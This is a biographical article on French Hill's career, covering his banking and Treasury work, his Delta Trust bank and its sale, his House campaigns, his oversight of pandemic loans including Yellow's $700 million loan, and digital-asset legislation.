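# French Hill: career from banking and the Treasury to chairman of the House Financial Services Committee

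## Education, Senate staff work and the Bush administration, 1975–1993

J. French Hill is a Republican politician and former banker who has represented Arkansas's 2nd congressional district, in the centre of the state, since January 2015 and has chaired the House Financial Services Committee since January 2025. Before Congress he worked for banks in Texas and Arkansas, for a US senator and for President George H. W. Bush, and he founded Delta Trust, a Little Rock bank. In November 2026 he won another term, beating Chris Jones by 127,649 votes to 123,567, according to Newsroom America's *Sanders Declares Arkansas Congressional Election Results* (2026). The unofficial national count by The Green Papers, an election-results website, lists 255 Democratic winners and 169 Republican ones. Hill's chairmanship therefore ends when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because House committee chairmen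 come from the majority party.

The committee handles most financial legislation in the House. Its subjects under House rules include banks, deposit insurance, monetary policy, insurance, international finance and the currency, according to the House Financial Services Committee. It also covers housing and the securities markets and oversees the Federal Reserve, the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators, according to CUInsight's *House Financial Services Committee*. The chairman's power comes mostly from controlling the agenda. Under the rules for 2023–2024, posted by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats, the chair could call extra meetings and hearings, cancel a regular monthly meeting and notify members of what each meeting would cover. A bill normally needs a committee vote before the full House considers it, so a chairman can usually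 stop one by never scheduling it. The ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee, has no such control. Passing a law is harder than stopping one because it also takes the full House, the Senate and the president.

### Dallas and the Senate

Hill finished high school in Little Rock in 1975 and earned an economics degree from Vanderbilt University in Nashville in 1979. *French Hill (politician)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists the degree as a Bachelor of Arts, but the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *French Hill (1956–)* and the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, whose text appears in Voteview's *HILL, French (1956-)*, both list it as a B.S. The directory is the official record, so B.S. is more likely correct.

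Hill began his career at InterFirst Bank-Dallas. From 1979 to 1982 he was a banking officer there and senior financial analyst in the planning and investment group of its holding company, according to a 1991 White House announcement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The announcement is the best source for the dates of his early career because the White House issued it at the time and it gives months as well as years for the later jobs.

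In September 1982, three years out of college, Hill went to Washington as a legislative assistant to John Tower, a Republican senator from Texas. Hill told Roll Call decades later that Tower wanted someone with practical experience to advise on banking and housing, and said, "I was certainly the only banker on his staff". Early in 1983 he moved to the staff of the Senate Banking Committee, where most of his colleagues were lawyers.

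Tower chaired the Banking Committee's housing subcommittee, although some biographies, including the one in the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, say he chaired the full committee. The finding aid to Hill's files from these years, SU Archives' *J. French Hill Papers* at Southwestern University in Texas, confirms Tower's subcommittee role and describes Hill's work. Hill answered mail, set up meetings and wrote memos, but he also researched and drafted briefs, speeches and statements, and spoke to outside groups when Tower was away. The 1,068 items in the files include 144 on South Texas, where constituents faced unemployment and a weak Mexican peso, and others on savings institutions that wanted to convert from mutual ownership to shares.

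The largest group of items on a single law, 225 in all, concerns the Secondary Mortgage Market Enhancement Act of 1984. Lenders that sell their home loans to investors can use the money to make new loans. The act made it easier for private firms to package such loans into securities, a business in which the federally chartered company Fannie Mae was already large. Another 52 items cover Tower's attempt to curb Fannie Mae's growth. Hill "played a major role" in the act's passage, according to *Hill, an Old Hand at Age 34, Takes Aim at Credit Crunch*, an American Banker profile from autumn 1991. The archive credits the law with lowering housing costs for American families, but one aide's papers are not enough to support that claim.

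Hill had promised to work for Tower for two years, and he left in October 1984, as the senator was preparing to retire. He returned to Texas and joined the Mason Best Company, a merchant bank, which invests its own money in companies as well as arranging finance for them. The firm made him a director in 1988. He told Roll Call that the pay was not much better than on the committee staff, except perhaps for bonuses.

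All of this banking was in Texas, and when the White House announced his appointment in 1991, it identified him as "J. French Hill, of Texas". Hill grew up in Arkansas, and his later campaign literature stresses his family's nine generations there, but he began his career as an Arkansas banker only after he left the Bush administration.

### Corporate finance at the Treasury

Hill's Senate job led to his job at the Treasury. Tower's Texan staff knew people around George Bush, then vice president, and Hill got to know Bush and his aides. In May 1989, four months into the Bush presidency, Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady appointed Hill Deputy Assistant Secretary for Corporate Finance. A deputy assistant secretary is a political appointee who ranks below the secretary, deputy secretary, under secretaries and assistant secretaries, and is senior enough to run a policy area but not to speak for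 the department on large questions.

Hill was a 32-year-old merchant banker. By his account, Brady's two top aides, David Mullins and Robert Glauber, were "brilliant guys, but they were Harvard Business School professors", and Brady chose him because he wanted people beside them who had worked in finance. (Mullins later became vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.) Hill's recollection is flattering to himself, but it fits his seven or eight years in banking.

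American Banker described the work as covering the competitiveness of US business and the growth of market economies in Eastern Europe. Work on Eastern Europe became urgent within months of his arrival, when communist governments fell across the region. Hill told Roll Call that he made a presentation to the State Department, which then agreed to let the Treasury plan and spend money from the US Agency for International Development. He said no other agency had been allowed to do that before. The programme set up training institutes for accountants and bankers in Central European capitals. It also hired retired accountants, securities lawyers and former bankers as senior advisers to finance ministries "from the Baltic down to the Black Sea".

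Asked what he would have done differently, Hill pointed to Russia, where privatisation had concentrated wealth among the oligarchs. He wished the United States had applied more of its proposals for Central Europe in Russia. He thought the programme had been right to start with the rule of law and a working regulatory system, but conceded that some of the countries were still struggling thirty years later.

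### The Structural Impediments Initiative

Hill's biographies also say he took part in the Structural Impediments Initiative, talks between the United States and Japan that Bush and Prime Minister Sosuke Uno launched in July 1989 and that continued into 1990. Japan had a large trade surplus at the time, while the United States had a large deficit. The talks dealt with practices and rules inside each economy that the other government thought were distorting trade, rather than the tariffs and quotas that trade talks usually cover.

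The White House's *Japan Structural Impediments Initiative Interim Report* (1990) lists what each government found wrong with the other:

- The US complaints about Japan were its pattern of saving and investment, land use, the distribution system, exclusionary business practices, pricing, and the *keiretsu*, groups of companies bound together by shareholdings and long-standing business ties.
- The Japanese complaints about the United States were its own saving and investment, companies' investment and productive capacity, corporate behaviour, government regulation, research and development, export promotion, and the education and training of workers.

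Saving and investment comes first on both lists for a reason of arithmetic. A country's current account balance (roughly, what it earns from abroad minus what it pays out) equals its national saving minus its investment at home:

current account = saving − investment

A country that saves more than it invests must therefore run a surplus, whatever its tariffs are. Japan could shrink its surplus by investing more at home, and the United States could shrink its deficit by saving more. Japan's surplus was already falling, from 4.5 percent of national product in fiscal 1986 to an estimated 1.9 percent in fiscal 1989.

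The biggest commitment in the U.S.-Japan Working Group's *Japan Structural Impediments Initiative Joint Report* (28 June 1990) follows from that equation. Japan planned about 430 trillion yen of public investment over the ten years from fiscal 1991, up more than 60 percent from an estimated 263 trillion in the previous ten. It planned to spend about 60 percent of the money on things close to daily life, such as housing, sewers, parks and local roads. Sewers reached 40 percent of the population in 1989, and the plan was to add about ten percentage points. The average home was to grow from 89 square metres to about 95 by fiscal 1995.

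Japan had already amended its planning laws that June to let cities identify idle plots and put them to use, and it had begun reviewing land taxes. In the interim report, Japan had also promised to loosen retail rules, including the law that restricted large shops. The American half of the joint report addressed Japan's seven complaints in turn, beginning with US saving.

Yearly budgets would still decide what Japan spent, "according to prevailing circumstances". The plan also left more of the spending for its later years, as the working group expected about 182 trillion yen in the first five years and some 248 trillion in the second five. The talks took place outside Section 301, the part of US trade law that allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices, so a missed target did not by itself bring a penalty under that law.

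The two governments were to judge the results themselves. Their officials agreed to meet three times in the first year and twice a year after that. Each spring each country would report on its own progress, and the two sides would review the reports together and publish them. After three years they would review the follow-up process, well before most of Japan's extra investment was due. The working group called its joint report "a historic document" on the day it made its promises, when there were no results yet to judge. The White House had been more careful in April, warning that "complete results will not come quickly".

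Hill's own role is hard to establish. The Federalist Society's *J. French Hill*, a biography on the conservative legal group's website, describes him as "representing the U.S. as a negotiator" and lists this among his key assignments at the Treasury. The society notes that the subjects of such biographies usually supply the text themselves. Charles Dallara, an assistant secretary, signed the joint report for the Treasury, alongside officials from five other US departments and offices, and Hill's name is not among the signatures. Neither the 1991 White House announcement nor the American Banker profile mentions the Japan talks, though both were written when the talks were recent and would have reflected well on him. Even *Meet French*, the biography on his campaign website, omits them.

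The claim could still be true. Officials below the signatories do much of the work in such talks, and two of Japan's complaints, about corporate investment and corporate behaviour, were within a corporate finance office's remit. Hill probably took part in the talks at the working level, but there is no good evidence that he led any part of them.

### The Economic Policy Council

On 4 September 1991 Bush appointed Hill, then 34, Special Assistant to the President and Executive Secretary to the Economic Policy Council. American Banker described the council as one of three cabinet-level committees that weighed decisions with large effects on the domestic economy. Bush chaired it and Brady presided in his absence, so Hill continued to work closely with Brady, who had brought him to the Treasury.

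Folder titles in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Olin Lewis Wethington Files* show that in 1989 and early 1990, while Hill was still at the Treasury, the council met on subjects including the minimum wage, steel imports, airline takeovers, the farm bill and the strategic oil reserve. It held four meetings in May 1989 on "Super 301", a tougher version of the retaliation law, and discussed the Structural Impediments Initiative in August and September 1989 and in January 1990.

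An executive secretary manages the work of a council like this but does not lead it. He prepares the meetings, puts the departments' positions in writing and tries to keep cabinet members from working against each other. Later descriptions make the job sound bigger. Hill told Roll Call that he was "the head" of the council, but that was not his title, since Bush was chairman. His campaign biography says he coordinated "all White House domestic and international economic policy". That is a fair summary of the council's purpose, but it omits the two other cabinet-level committees and the secretaries who made the decisions.

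Those secretaries disagreed with one another. Hill recalled Jack Kemp, the housing secretary, as the administration's advocate for supply-side economics, the view that lower taxes lead to faster growth. Brady and the budget director, Richard Darman, put a balanced budget first, even if that required higher taxes. When Hill came to discuss housing policy, Kemp would want to talk about Abraham Lincoln. Hill said that having such an active cabinet member around made the job "a lot of fun, but harder".

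### The credit crunch of 1991

The council's urgent business that September was a slump in loan growth amid a weak economy. Such a slump has two broad explanations, which call for different remedies. Businesses may want fewer loans because their sales are poor, in which case easier rules for banks will do little. Or banks may be turning down sound borrowers because they have lost money on earlier loans or fear that examiners will mark down new ones. Bush and his aides put much of the blame on overzealous regulators.

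Hill told American Banker that no one could know how much of the slump came from regulation. He described the president's position as "We don't want inappropriate regulatory practice to account for any of it". That is a reason to correct bad supervision wherever it occurs, but it doesn't show how much lending would return as a result.

The administration had been discussing the problem for over a year. Brady and Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher had warned of regulatory excess in 1990, and that November Bush called bankers, business leaders and regulators to a meeting on it. Nothing came of the meeting, so in January 1991 he pressed the Treasury to act. The council took up the matter around the time of Hill's appointment, met three times in four weeks and produced a package of regulatory relief, which the administration announced on 8 October. Hill cited this history to rebut the suggestion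 that the White House had become concerned about the credit crunch because an election was coming. The history shows that the concern predated the campaign, but it does not explain why the work sped up when it did.

Bankers were pleased with the council's new prominence and with Hill. Robert Dugger, chief economist of the American Bankers Association, whose members stood to gain from lighter supervision, praised Hill's "superb mix" of private and public experience.

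Hill's files include a folder for a working-group meeting on "Bank Regulatory Burden" in the Roosevelt Room of the White House on 12 June 1992, eight months after the October package. The folder appears in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Selected Records of The Council of Economic Advisors* (2012). Bush lost the election that November, and Hill stayed until the administration ended in January 1993. That month, Brady gave him the Treasury's Distinguished Service Award.

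## Arkansas banking and the first House campaign, 1993–2014

In March 1993, two months after the Bush administration ended, Hill moved back to Little Rock to work for First Commercial Corporation, a bank holding company, meaning that its main business was owning banks. By the end of 1997 it had stakes in 28 banks, 17 in Arkansas and most of the rest in Texas, with $6.9 billion in assets and about 3,300 employees. It was then the largest multi-bank holding company based in Arkansas, according to First Commercial Corporation's *Form 10-K* (1998), its annual filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

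Hill was one of First Commercial's nine principal executives and ran trust, investment banking and brokerage. A trust department manages money and property for families, estates and pension plans, and a brokerage buys and sells securities for customers. Both earn fees, whereas a bank earns most of its income from interest on loans. These businesses were a small part of First Commercial, which told investors that its non-bank subsidiaries, including the trust company and the brokerage, earned too little to need separate reporting. But Hill knew this business best, and he later built his own bank around it.

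First Commercial had grown by buying other banks, and by 1998 few were left to buy. Its chairman, Barnett Grace, told shareholders this was a reason to end the bank's independence, along with the growing importance of technology and competition from insurers and brokerages, according to Talk Business & Politics' *Happy Investors Weigh Prospects for Regions*. That February, First Commercial agreed to merge into Regions Financial, of Birmingham, Alabama. Regions offered 1.7 of its shares for each First Commercial share, valuing the deal at about $2.7 billion, as Regions Financial and First Commercial Corporation (1998) announced. The merger was approved by 74 percent of the First Commercial shareholders who voted.

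The merger explains a discrepancy between Hill's biographies. His campaign biography calls him a former "senior executive with Regions Bank", while the Encyclopedia of Arkansas lists him at First Commercial from 1993 to 1998. The companies expected to complete the merger in the third quarter of 1998, and Hill was running his own company by the autumn of 1999, so Regions could have employed him for about a year at most, after more than five years at First Commercial.

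### What Hill and his partners bought

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2014) reported that Hill and other investors bought Delta Trust. That account is closer to the truth than his campaign's statement that he started it "from scratch".

On 8 September 1999 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1999) approved a plan by Delta Trust & Banking Corporation, a new company in Little Rock, to become a bank holding company by buying at least 80 percent of SEA Bancshares. SEA Bancshares owned Southeast Arkansas Bank in Parkdale, a small town in Ashley County. The bank dated from 1910 and had about $60 million in assets and four branches, all in the rural south-east of the state.

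*Capital Idea*, an Arkansas Business item from the time, describes Hill as the "ring leader" of a group trying to raise $5 million to $7 million for a controlling interest. His partner was Tom Pugh Jr., whose family already controlled the Parkdale bank with George Pugh's family. Tom Pugh Sr. was to stay on as chairman. According to Arkansas Business, the group sold shares privately at $225 each, and the founding families kept a stake. In 2014 a Pugh, Thomas Jr., was still the largest shareholder, with nearly 10.5 percent, while Hill had 3.14 percent.

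The holding company was new, as were some of the investors, the Little Rock headquarters and the plan to add trust and brokerage services. The bank was 89 years old and already had a charter (its legal permission to operate), depositors and borrowers. It took the name Delta Trust & Bank in 2000. Hill can fairly call himself the founder of Delta Trust & Banking Corporation, but it is wrong to say he built the bank "from scratch."

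### Growth and the 2008 crisis

Delta Trust was a small community bank, taking deposits and lending mainly in its own area, with a large trust department. At the end of 2013 it had $319 million in loans and $377 million in deposits, according to Simmons First (2014), the company that bought it. It also looked after $813 million in trust assets, almost twice the bank's own total assets. The trust assets belonged to customers, so they don't count toward the bank's size. Delta Trust also sold insurance, made mortgages and ran a brokerage that traded bonds for clients including the state treasurer.

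The Democrat-Gazette put its growth at $61 million in assets in 1999 to more than $430 million in 2014, a sevenfold rise. The annual rate is:

(430 ÷ 61)^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percent a year

Little of this growth came from acquisitions. The only known acquisition after 1999 was in September 2001, when regulators closed Sinclair National Bank in Gravette, in north-west Arkansas. Delta Trust paid a $551,000 premium to take over its insured deposits and two branches, and bought $4.9 million of its assets, according to the FDIC (2001), the federal deposit insurer. The deposits came to about $25 million. Even if every customer had stayed, that would be about 7 percent of the $369 million Delta Trust added over the whole period.

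The growth was uneven, though, and for years it earned very little. These are some of the yearly figures that Arkansas Business published in 2014:

| Year | Total assets | Net income | Cash dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $124.6 million | $10,000 | none |
| 2003 | $183.5 million | −$219,000 | none |
| 2005 | $211.6 million | $573,000 | none |
| 2007 | $216.2 million | $1.01 million | $181,000 |
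| 2008 | $242.8 million | $848,000 | none |
| 2009 | $294.5 million | $552,000 | none |
| 2010 | $372.4 million | $2.93 million | $659,000 |
| 2012 | $431.9 million | $4.37 million | $1.05 million |
| 2013 | $431.4 million | $4.30 million | $1.13 million |

Delta Trust had no annual loss during the financial crisis, though its profit fell by nearly half between 2007 and 2009 and it stopped paying dividends for two years. It raised new capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses and limits how much a bank can safely lend, which allowed it to keep expanding while many other banks were shrinking. Arkansas Business reported in 2009 that the bank's third share sale raised $6.4 million, and later put the figure at more than $7 million. About $1.4 million came from Stephen LaFrance Sr., of the family behind the USA Drug chain. In 2009 Delta Trust also opened a branch in Fayetteville and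 hired a new president, Chris Roberts, who had built and sold another Arkansas bank.

The next three years were the bank's best. Its assets doubled between 2007 and 2012, and its profits more than quadrupled. A long-time shareholder gave much of the credit to Roberts and the loan officers hired after him. Hill deserves some too, since he was chairman and chief executive throughout, but he also ran the bank during the lean decade before. Investors in 2009 paid $290 a share, only 29 percent more than the original buyers had paid ten years earlier.

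### The sale to Simmons

Delta Trust began looking for a buyer in May 2011. It hired a Dallas firm to approach a few Arkansas banks and dozens of out-of-state companies, according to Arkansas Business' *Simmons’ Deal for Delta Trust*. Simmons First National, a larger bank holding company based in Pine Bluff, declined that June. Six months later it asked about buying just the trust business and the four southeastern branches, and Delta Trust refused.

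In February 2013 the LaFrance family and other investors made a cash offer that would have replaced Hill as both chairman and chief executive. The talks failed over price. Insiders said one obstacle was the cost of buying out unexercised options and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Hill held most of them, and the LaFrance group did not want to pay a premium to managers whose shares had gained less than 3 percent a year in the company's first decade.

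Delta Trust's directors went back to Simmons in August 2013, and the two companies announced a deal on 24 March 2014. Simmons agreed to pay about $66 million, or 1.6 times book value (assets minus debts). Shareholders could take 15.1428 Simmons shares or $545.14 in cash for each Delta Trust share, with total cash limited to about $10 million. At the cash price, anyone who had bought at $225 in 1999 gained about 6 percent a year before dividends, and the 2009 investors gained over 13 percent.

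Hill said Delta Trust needed a partner to offer its investment, trust and insurance services over a wider area. Insiders at Delta Trust had said it would become efficient at $1 billion in assets, and it had less than half that. George Makris, the chief executive of Simmons, said of the number of banks on the market generally that some bankers were "getting tired of the regulatory burden".

Most of what Hill received is public:

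- His shares were worth $2.1 million.
- Simmons paid him $1.5 million for his warrants and options.
- His executive retirement plan had built up $422,325.
- He also received an $885,300 bonus under a clause in his employment contract that covered a change of control, as Arkansas Business' *Simmons First Proxy* reported in 2015.

Together that is about $4.9 million before tax. It is not all profit, because it doesn't subtract what Hill originally paid for the shares.

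The announcement came eight weeks before the Republican primary, and the sale closed on 31 August, nine weeks before the general election, according to Talk Business & Politics' *Simmons First Completes $66 Million Delta Trust Acquisition* (2014). The campaign probably did not cause the sale, since the bank had been looking for a buyer for almost three years. But the terms suited a candidate, because Hill's contract for his new job at Simmons provided severance of up to $987,500 if he left for any reason within two years.

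### The Republican primary

The seat was open because Tim Griffin, the Republican who had held it since 2011, was running for lieutenant governor. Hill had never run for public office. His opponents in the primary were Ann Clemmer, a state representative who taught political science, and Conrad Reynolds, a retired army colonel.

By the end of March, Hill had raised $870,247, compared with Clemmer's $149,319 and Reynolds's $99,072, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2014). He argued that banking had given him "hands-on practical experience" and that his years working in the Senate and the Bush administration meant he would need no on-the-job training. His platform was conventional for a Republican that year. He wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, simplify the tax code, abolish the Department of Education and add a balanced budget amendment to the Constitution.

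Clemmer and Reynolds agreed with much of that, so they attacked Hill's loyalty to the party instead. Reynolds said Washington did not need more bankers like Hill. Both criticised him for helping lead a successful 2011 campaign to raise Little Rock's sales tax from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Clemmer also said Hill had voted in the 2004 Democratic primary. State records supported her, but Hill insisted he had voted in the Republican primary and pointed out that he had co-chaired George W. Bush's re-election campaign in Arkansas that year.

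The most damaging criticism of Hill concerned donations to Martha Shoffner, a Democrat and former state treasurer. She was convicted in March 2014 on 14 bribery and extortion charges, after a bond broker testified to secretly paying her $36,000. Hill had given her re-election campaign $250 in 2009, and Delta Trust had given $2,000. At a debate in April, Clemmer asked Hill why he had not given the money to a Republican. Hill replied that Shoffner had no Republican opponent in 2010 and that he had supported the party for decades, according to Arkansas Business' *French Hill Criticized in GOP Debate Over Donation*.

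It did him little harm with Republican voters. On 20 May he won 29,916 votes, or 55.1 percent, to Clemmer's 22.8 and Reynolds's 22.1, as Ballotpedia's *Arkansas' 2nd Congressional District elections, 2014* records. He avoided a runoff because he won more than half the vote.

### The general election

His Democratic opponent was Patrick Hays, who had been mayor of North Little Rock for 24 years. They were on good terms before the race, and in December 2012 Hill presented Hays with an award for civic achievement. A poll in the summer of 2014 showed Hill ahead by 44 percent to 43, well within its margin of error.

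Hill presented himself as a businessman running against a career politician. In late September he began airing an advertisement that accused Hays of raising his own salary more than 20 times and raising taxes to pay for it. Hays's campaign answered that the city council set the salary, which was about the same as in similar cities.

Three days later Hays attacked Hill over the bank in an advertisement. It said that Hill and his colleagues had donated to Shoffner and "it paid off big time", because she directed $700 million in tax dollars to Delta Trust. It added that Shoffner was convicted but the bank "got to keep the money". Hill responded by calling Hays a liar.

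The dollar figure was roughly right. The state bought $690 million of bonds through Delta Trust in four years ($25 million in 2009, $200 million in 2010, $230 million in 2011 and $235 million in 2012), according to treasury records that Hays's campaign gave the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. But the claim that the bank kept the money was false. Delta Trust was only the broker and earned a commission, while the state owned the bonds and collected the interest and principal.

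There was little evidence of a payoff either. The treasurer's chief investment officer said the office chose among competing bids from brokers and had passed over the best rate only once, in a deal with the firm that employed the bribing broker. Several other brokers sold the state more bonds than Delta Trust did, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Shoffner ad roils Hill, Hays race*. The state's deputy legislative auditor said his staff had found no sign that the donations affected the purchases. No one explained during the campaign why the bank's share of the business rose so steeply in 2010, but a rise that follows a donation is weak evidence of a bribe, especially when the donations totaled $2,250.

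The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's organisation for House races, went further. It claimed, including in a graph, that taxpayer money going to Hill's bank had risen by 800 percent after his donation. An increase from $25 million to $200 million is 700 percent. The DCCC also claimed in an advertisement that the bank had paid fines for "illegal investment sales". Its evidence was a single $2,000 penalty from 2004, when Delta Trust's brokerage traded for a client in North Dakota without being registered there. Jason Tolbert pointed out in *DCCC Hits New Low With Ad Attacking Delta Trust & Bank* that the client had moved and that the firm stopped trading once it noticed. Tolbert is a conservative columnist, but he quoted the committee's own explanation.

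Reporting on the race for a local newspaper, Hofheimer (2014) concluded that both candidates were implying misconduct where there appeared to be none.

Hill wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, while Hays said he would have voted against it but now preferred to amend it. Hays backed a plan to raise Arkansas's hourly minimum wage from $6.25 to $8.50 by 2017. Hill said he was still asking employers and economists how the increase would affect jobs, according to Arkansas Business' *Hill, Hays Locked in Bitter Fight for House Seat*.

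On 4 November Hill won with 123,073 votes (51.9 percent) to 103,477 (43.6 percent). Most of the remaining votes went to the Libertarian, Debbie Standiford. Hill resigned from Simmons on 31 December and took his seat in the House three days later.

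## Committee member in the House, 2015–2024

Hill spent his first ten years in Congress on the Financial Services Committee. His assignments included a task force on terrorism financing and subcommittees on capital markets and monetary policy, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas. In 2021–2022, with Republicans in the minority, he was ranking member of the housing and insurance subcommittee, according to *Rep. French Hill Bio*, a profile from NMHC, a trade group for apartment owners. After Republicans won the House in November 2022, Hill became the full committee's vice chairman and the first chairman of its digital assets subcommittee. He also sat on the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees and on the Republican Steering Committee, which decides the party's committee assignments, according to the Federalist Society.

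Two of his bills show his approach to bank regulation. The first concerned the Volcker rule, which stops banks from trading for their own profit. Hill's bill exempted banks that had less than $10 billion in assets and did little trading. It also made the Federal Reserve the only agency that could write the rule, a power it shared with four other agencies. The House passed the bill 300 to 104 in April 2018. The exemption became law a month later as part of a wider banking act, but the change to the Fed's powers did not.

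The other bill was the Small LENDER Act. A 2010 law requires lenders to report data on small-business loan applications, including the race and sex of the owners, so that regulators can look for discrimination. The CFPB's 2023 rule covered lenders that made at least 100 such loans a year. Hill wanted to raise the threshold to 500 and to count only loans to firms with revenue of $1 million or less, instead of $5 million. According to the NMHC profile, he reasoned that the paperwork would lead small lenders to offer less credit. But regulators would then learn least about places where small banks do most of the lending. The bill had not become law by the end of 2024.

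Both bills kept the rule for large banks and exempted banks below a certain size. Delta Trust would have been far below the Volcker threshold.

### Overseeing the pandemic loans

In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a $2 trillion relief law. It gave the Treasury $500 billion to lend and invest, and created a five-member Congressional Oversight Commission to examine how the Treasury and the Federal Reserve used the money (Straus and Egar, *COVID-19 Congressional Oversight Commission (COC)*, 2020). Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, appointed Hill to the commission that April, citing his Treasury and banking experience (Roll Call, *Hill named to new pandemic aid watchdog group*, 2020). Congressional leaders were supposed to choose a chair together but never did, so the NMHC profile is wrong to call Hill "co-chair".

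Most of the $500 billion was to support emergency lending by the Fed. The Treasury could lend the other $46 billion itself: $25 billion to passenger airlines and related businesses, $4 billion to cargo airlines and $17 billion to "businesses critical to maintaining national security". The commission had to report every 30 days on how the lending affected the economy, how much the government disclosed and whether taxpayers got value. It did not oversee a separate programme that paid airline workers' wages.

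In *Getting to work*, Hill (2020) argued that the commission should start by asking the Treasury and the Fed for their overall strategy. He thought its job differed from oversight of the 2008 bank rescue because this time there was no mismanagement to investigate, with "none but the Black Swan invader to blame". But there turned out to be mismanagement to investigate in the loan that took up most of the commission's attention.

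The Treasury made only 11 national security loans, worth $735.9 million, or about 4 percent of the money available. The trucking company YRC Worldwide, later renamed Yellow, got $700 million of the amount lent. A company could qualify by holding a top-priority defence contract or a top secret clearance. Yellow had neither, so it relied on a third route the Treasury had added, certification by the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence.

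Neither the Treasury nor the Pentagon took responsibility for that decision. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin testified that his department had consulted the Pentagon on the eligibility rules and "did not second-guess" its certifications. Pentagon officials replied that they had not helped write the rules, according to the Congressional Oversight Commission (2020). The commission thought the Pentagon's own criteria were so loose that a great many defence contractors could have met them.

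It also criticised the lending decisions. To pass the Treasury's credit test, a company had to meet two of three conditions:

- Its existing debt was less than 6 times its 2019 earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).
- Those earnings were more than 1.5 times its debt payments for 2020.
- Its secured debt was less than 75 percent of its tangible assets.

The other ten borrowers were young, growing companies. Some had no positive earnings, so the Treasury based the size of their loans on collateral. Seven of the 11 borrowers reported pandemic losses at least as large as their 2019 revenue, and one, SpinLaunch, reported losses 14,000 percent greater. The reported losses could be this large because applicants could count revenue they had expected but not yet earned.

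Emails the commission later obtained show that on 22 June 2020 Pentagon staff told the Treasury they would recommend certifying Yellow. Two days later they said they would not, because the Justice Department was suing Yellow for allegedly overbilling the military. The Treasury then asked for an urgent call between Mnuchin and Defense Secretary Mark Esper. They spoke on 26 June, and Esper certified Yellow the same day, according to the Congressional Oversight Commission (2023). St. Louis Public Radio's *Overland Park trucking company got $700 million federal loan over Pentagon objections* (2022) reported a similar account that Democratic staff on a separate House subcommittee had published that year. The sequence suggests that the call changed the outcome, although the emails do not show what the two men said.

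Officials had justified the loan by saying that Yellow carried 68 percent of the Pentagon's less-than-truckload freight (small shipments that share a trailer). The figure came from Yellow and its representatives, and the Pentagon never checked it. The commission estimated the share at 20 to 40 percent. Crowley Logistics, the contractor that hired Yellow for this work, thought other truckers could easily replace Yellow.

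In spring 2021 Hill called the loan "a mistake" and said there was no evidence that Yellow was critical to national security, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Trucking firm's loan of $700M from U.S. a mistake*. He also objected to its purpose, because Congress had meant the loans to cover losses from the pandemic and $400 million of this one was for new tractors and trailers. Mnuchin said he was "quite proud" of the loan, which he believed had saved the company and its 30,000 jobs, and predicted that taxpayers would make money on it.

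The commission noted that Yellow spent $570,000 on lobbying in 2020 and nothing in 2019. That is weak evidence that lobbying got Yellow the loan, since a company close to bankruptcy would lobby for help whether or not lobbying worked. Members of Congress from both parties also wrote letters supporting Yellow.

The commission was more favourable to the Fed. One Fed programme, which supported markets for securities backed by consumer and business loans, lent only $4.4 billion of a possible $100 billion. The Congressional Oversight Commission (2021) concluded that simply announcing the programme had helped private lending recover. That is plausible, but the announcement's effect is hard to isolate because the government was supporting markets in many other ways at the time.

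By then both Democrats had left. Hill publicly urged their party's leaders to appoint replacements, but they did not. He and Pat Toomey, the other remaining Republican, later supported closing the commission more than two years early, arguing that other watchdogs would continue the work. Toomey retired in January 2023, leaving Hill as the only member until it closed that June, according to Government Executive's *The congressional COVID-19 oversight commission is about to sunset* (2023).

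In his final report on Yellow, which Toomey had helped to draft, Hill recommended that Congress never again create an open-ended loan programme for one sector. If it did, he said, it should define who qualified and exclude companies already in poor financial condition. He also urged the Treasury to sell its Yellow shares and the loan before the loan came due in September 2024.

Yellow went bankrupt that summer, as Hill had feared, but sales of its real estate in bankruptcy raised almost $2 billion. The company repaid the full $700 million with $151 million in interest, according to Trucking Dive. Hill had been too pessimistic about the collateral, and selling the loan early would probably have meant accepting a discount. The repayment does not affect his other argument, that Yellow never qualified for the loan.

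### Stablecoins and FIT21

One of the digital assets subcommittee's two main questions was how to regulate stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. An issuer typically holds a dollar in cash or short-term government debt for each token and promises to redeem tokens on demand. If holders doubt the reserves, they rush to sell. In March 2023 USD Coin, one of the largest stablecoins, fell below 90 cents after its issuer disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The coin recovered when the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

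The committee approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, but the full House never voted on it. A major dispute was whether state regulators could approve issuers without the Fed's consent. Congress did not pass a stablecoin law until the GENIUS Act of 2025.

The other question was market structure, meaning which federal regulator should oversee which tokens and trading platforms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares and bonds. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision, these also include any arrangement in which people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Many token sales arguably fit that description. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives. It can pursue fraud in the ordinary buying and selling of commodities but has no general power to supervise the platforms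 where that happens. A platform trading tokens that were not securities could therefore operate without a full federal regulator. Companies and the SEC fought in court over which tokens were securities.

Hill helped write the House's answer, the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act, or FIT21. Its formal sponsor was Glenn Thompson, chairman of the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC. The bill divided tokens mainly by the blockchain, or shared digital ledger, on which they ran:

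- If the blockchain was working and decentralised, the token was generally a digital commodity under the CFTC.
- If it was working but not decentralised, the SEC generally had authority over the token.

A blockchain counted as decentralised only if, for the previous 12 months, nobody had unilateral control over it and neither the issuer nor anyone connected to it owned 20 percent or more of the tokens. Exceptions depended on who held a token and how they got it. For example, a token bought by an ordinary customer on a registered exchange could be a commodity while the issuer's own holdings were still under the SEC.

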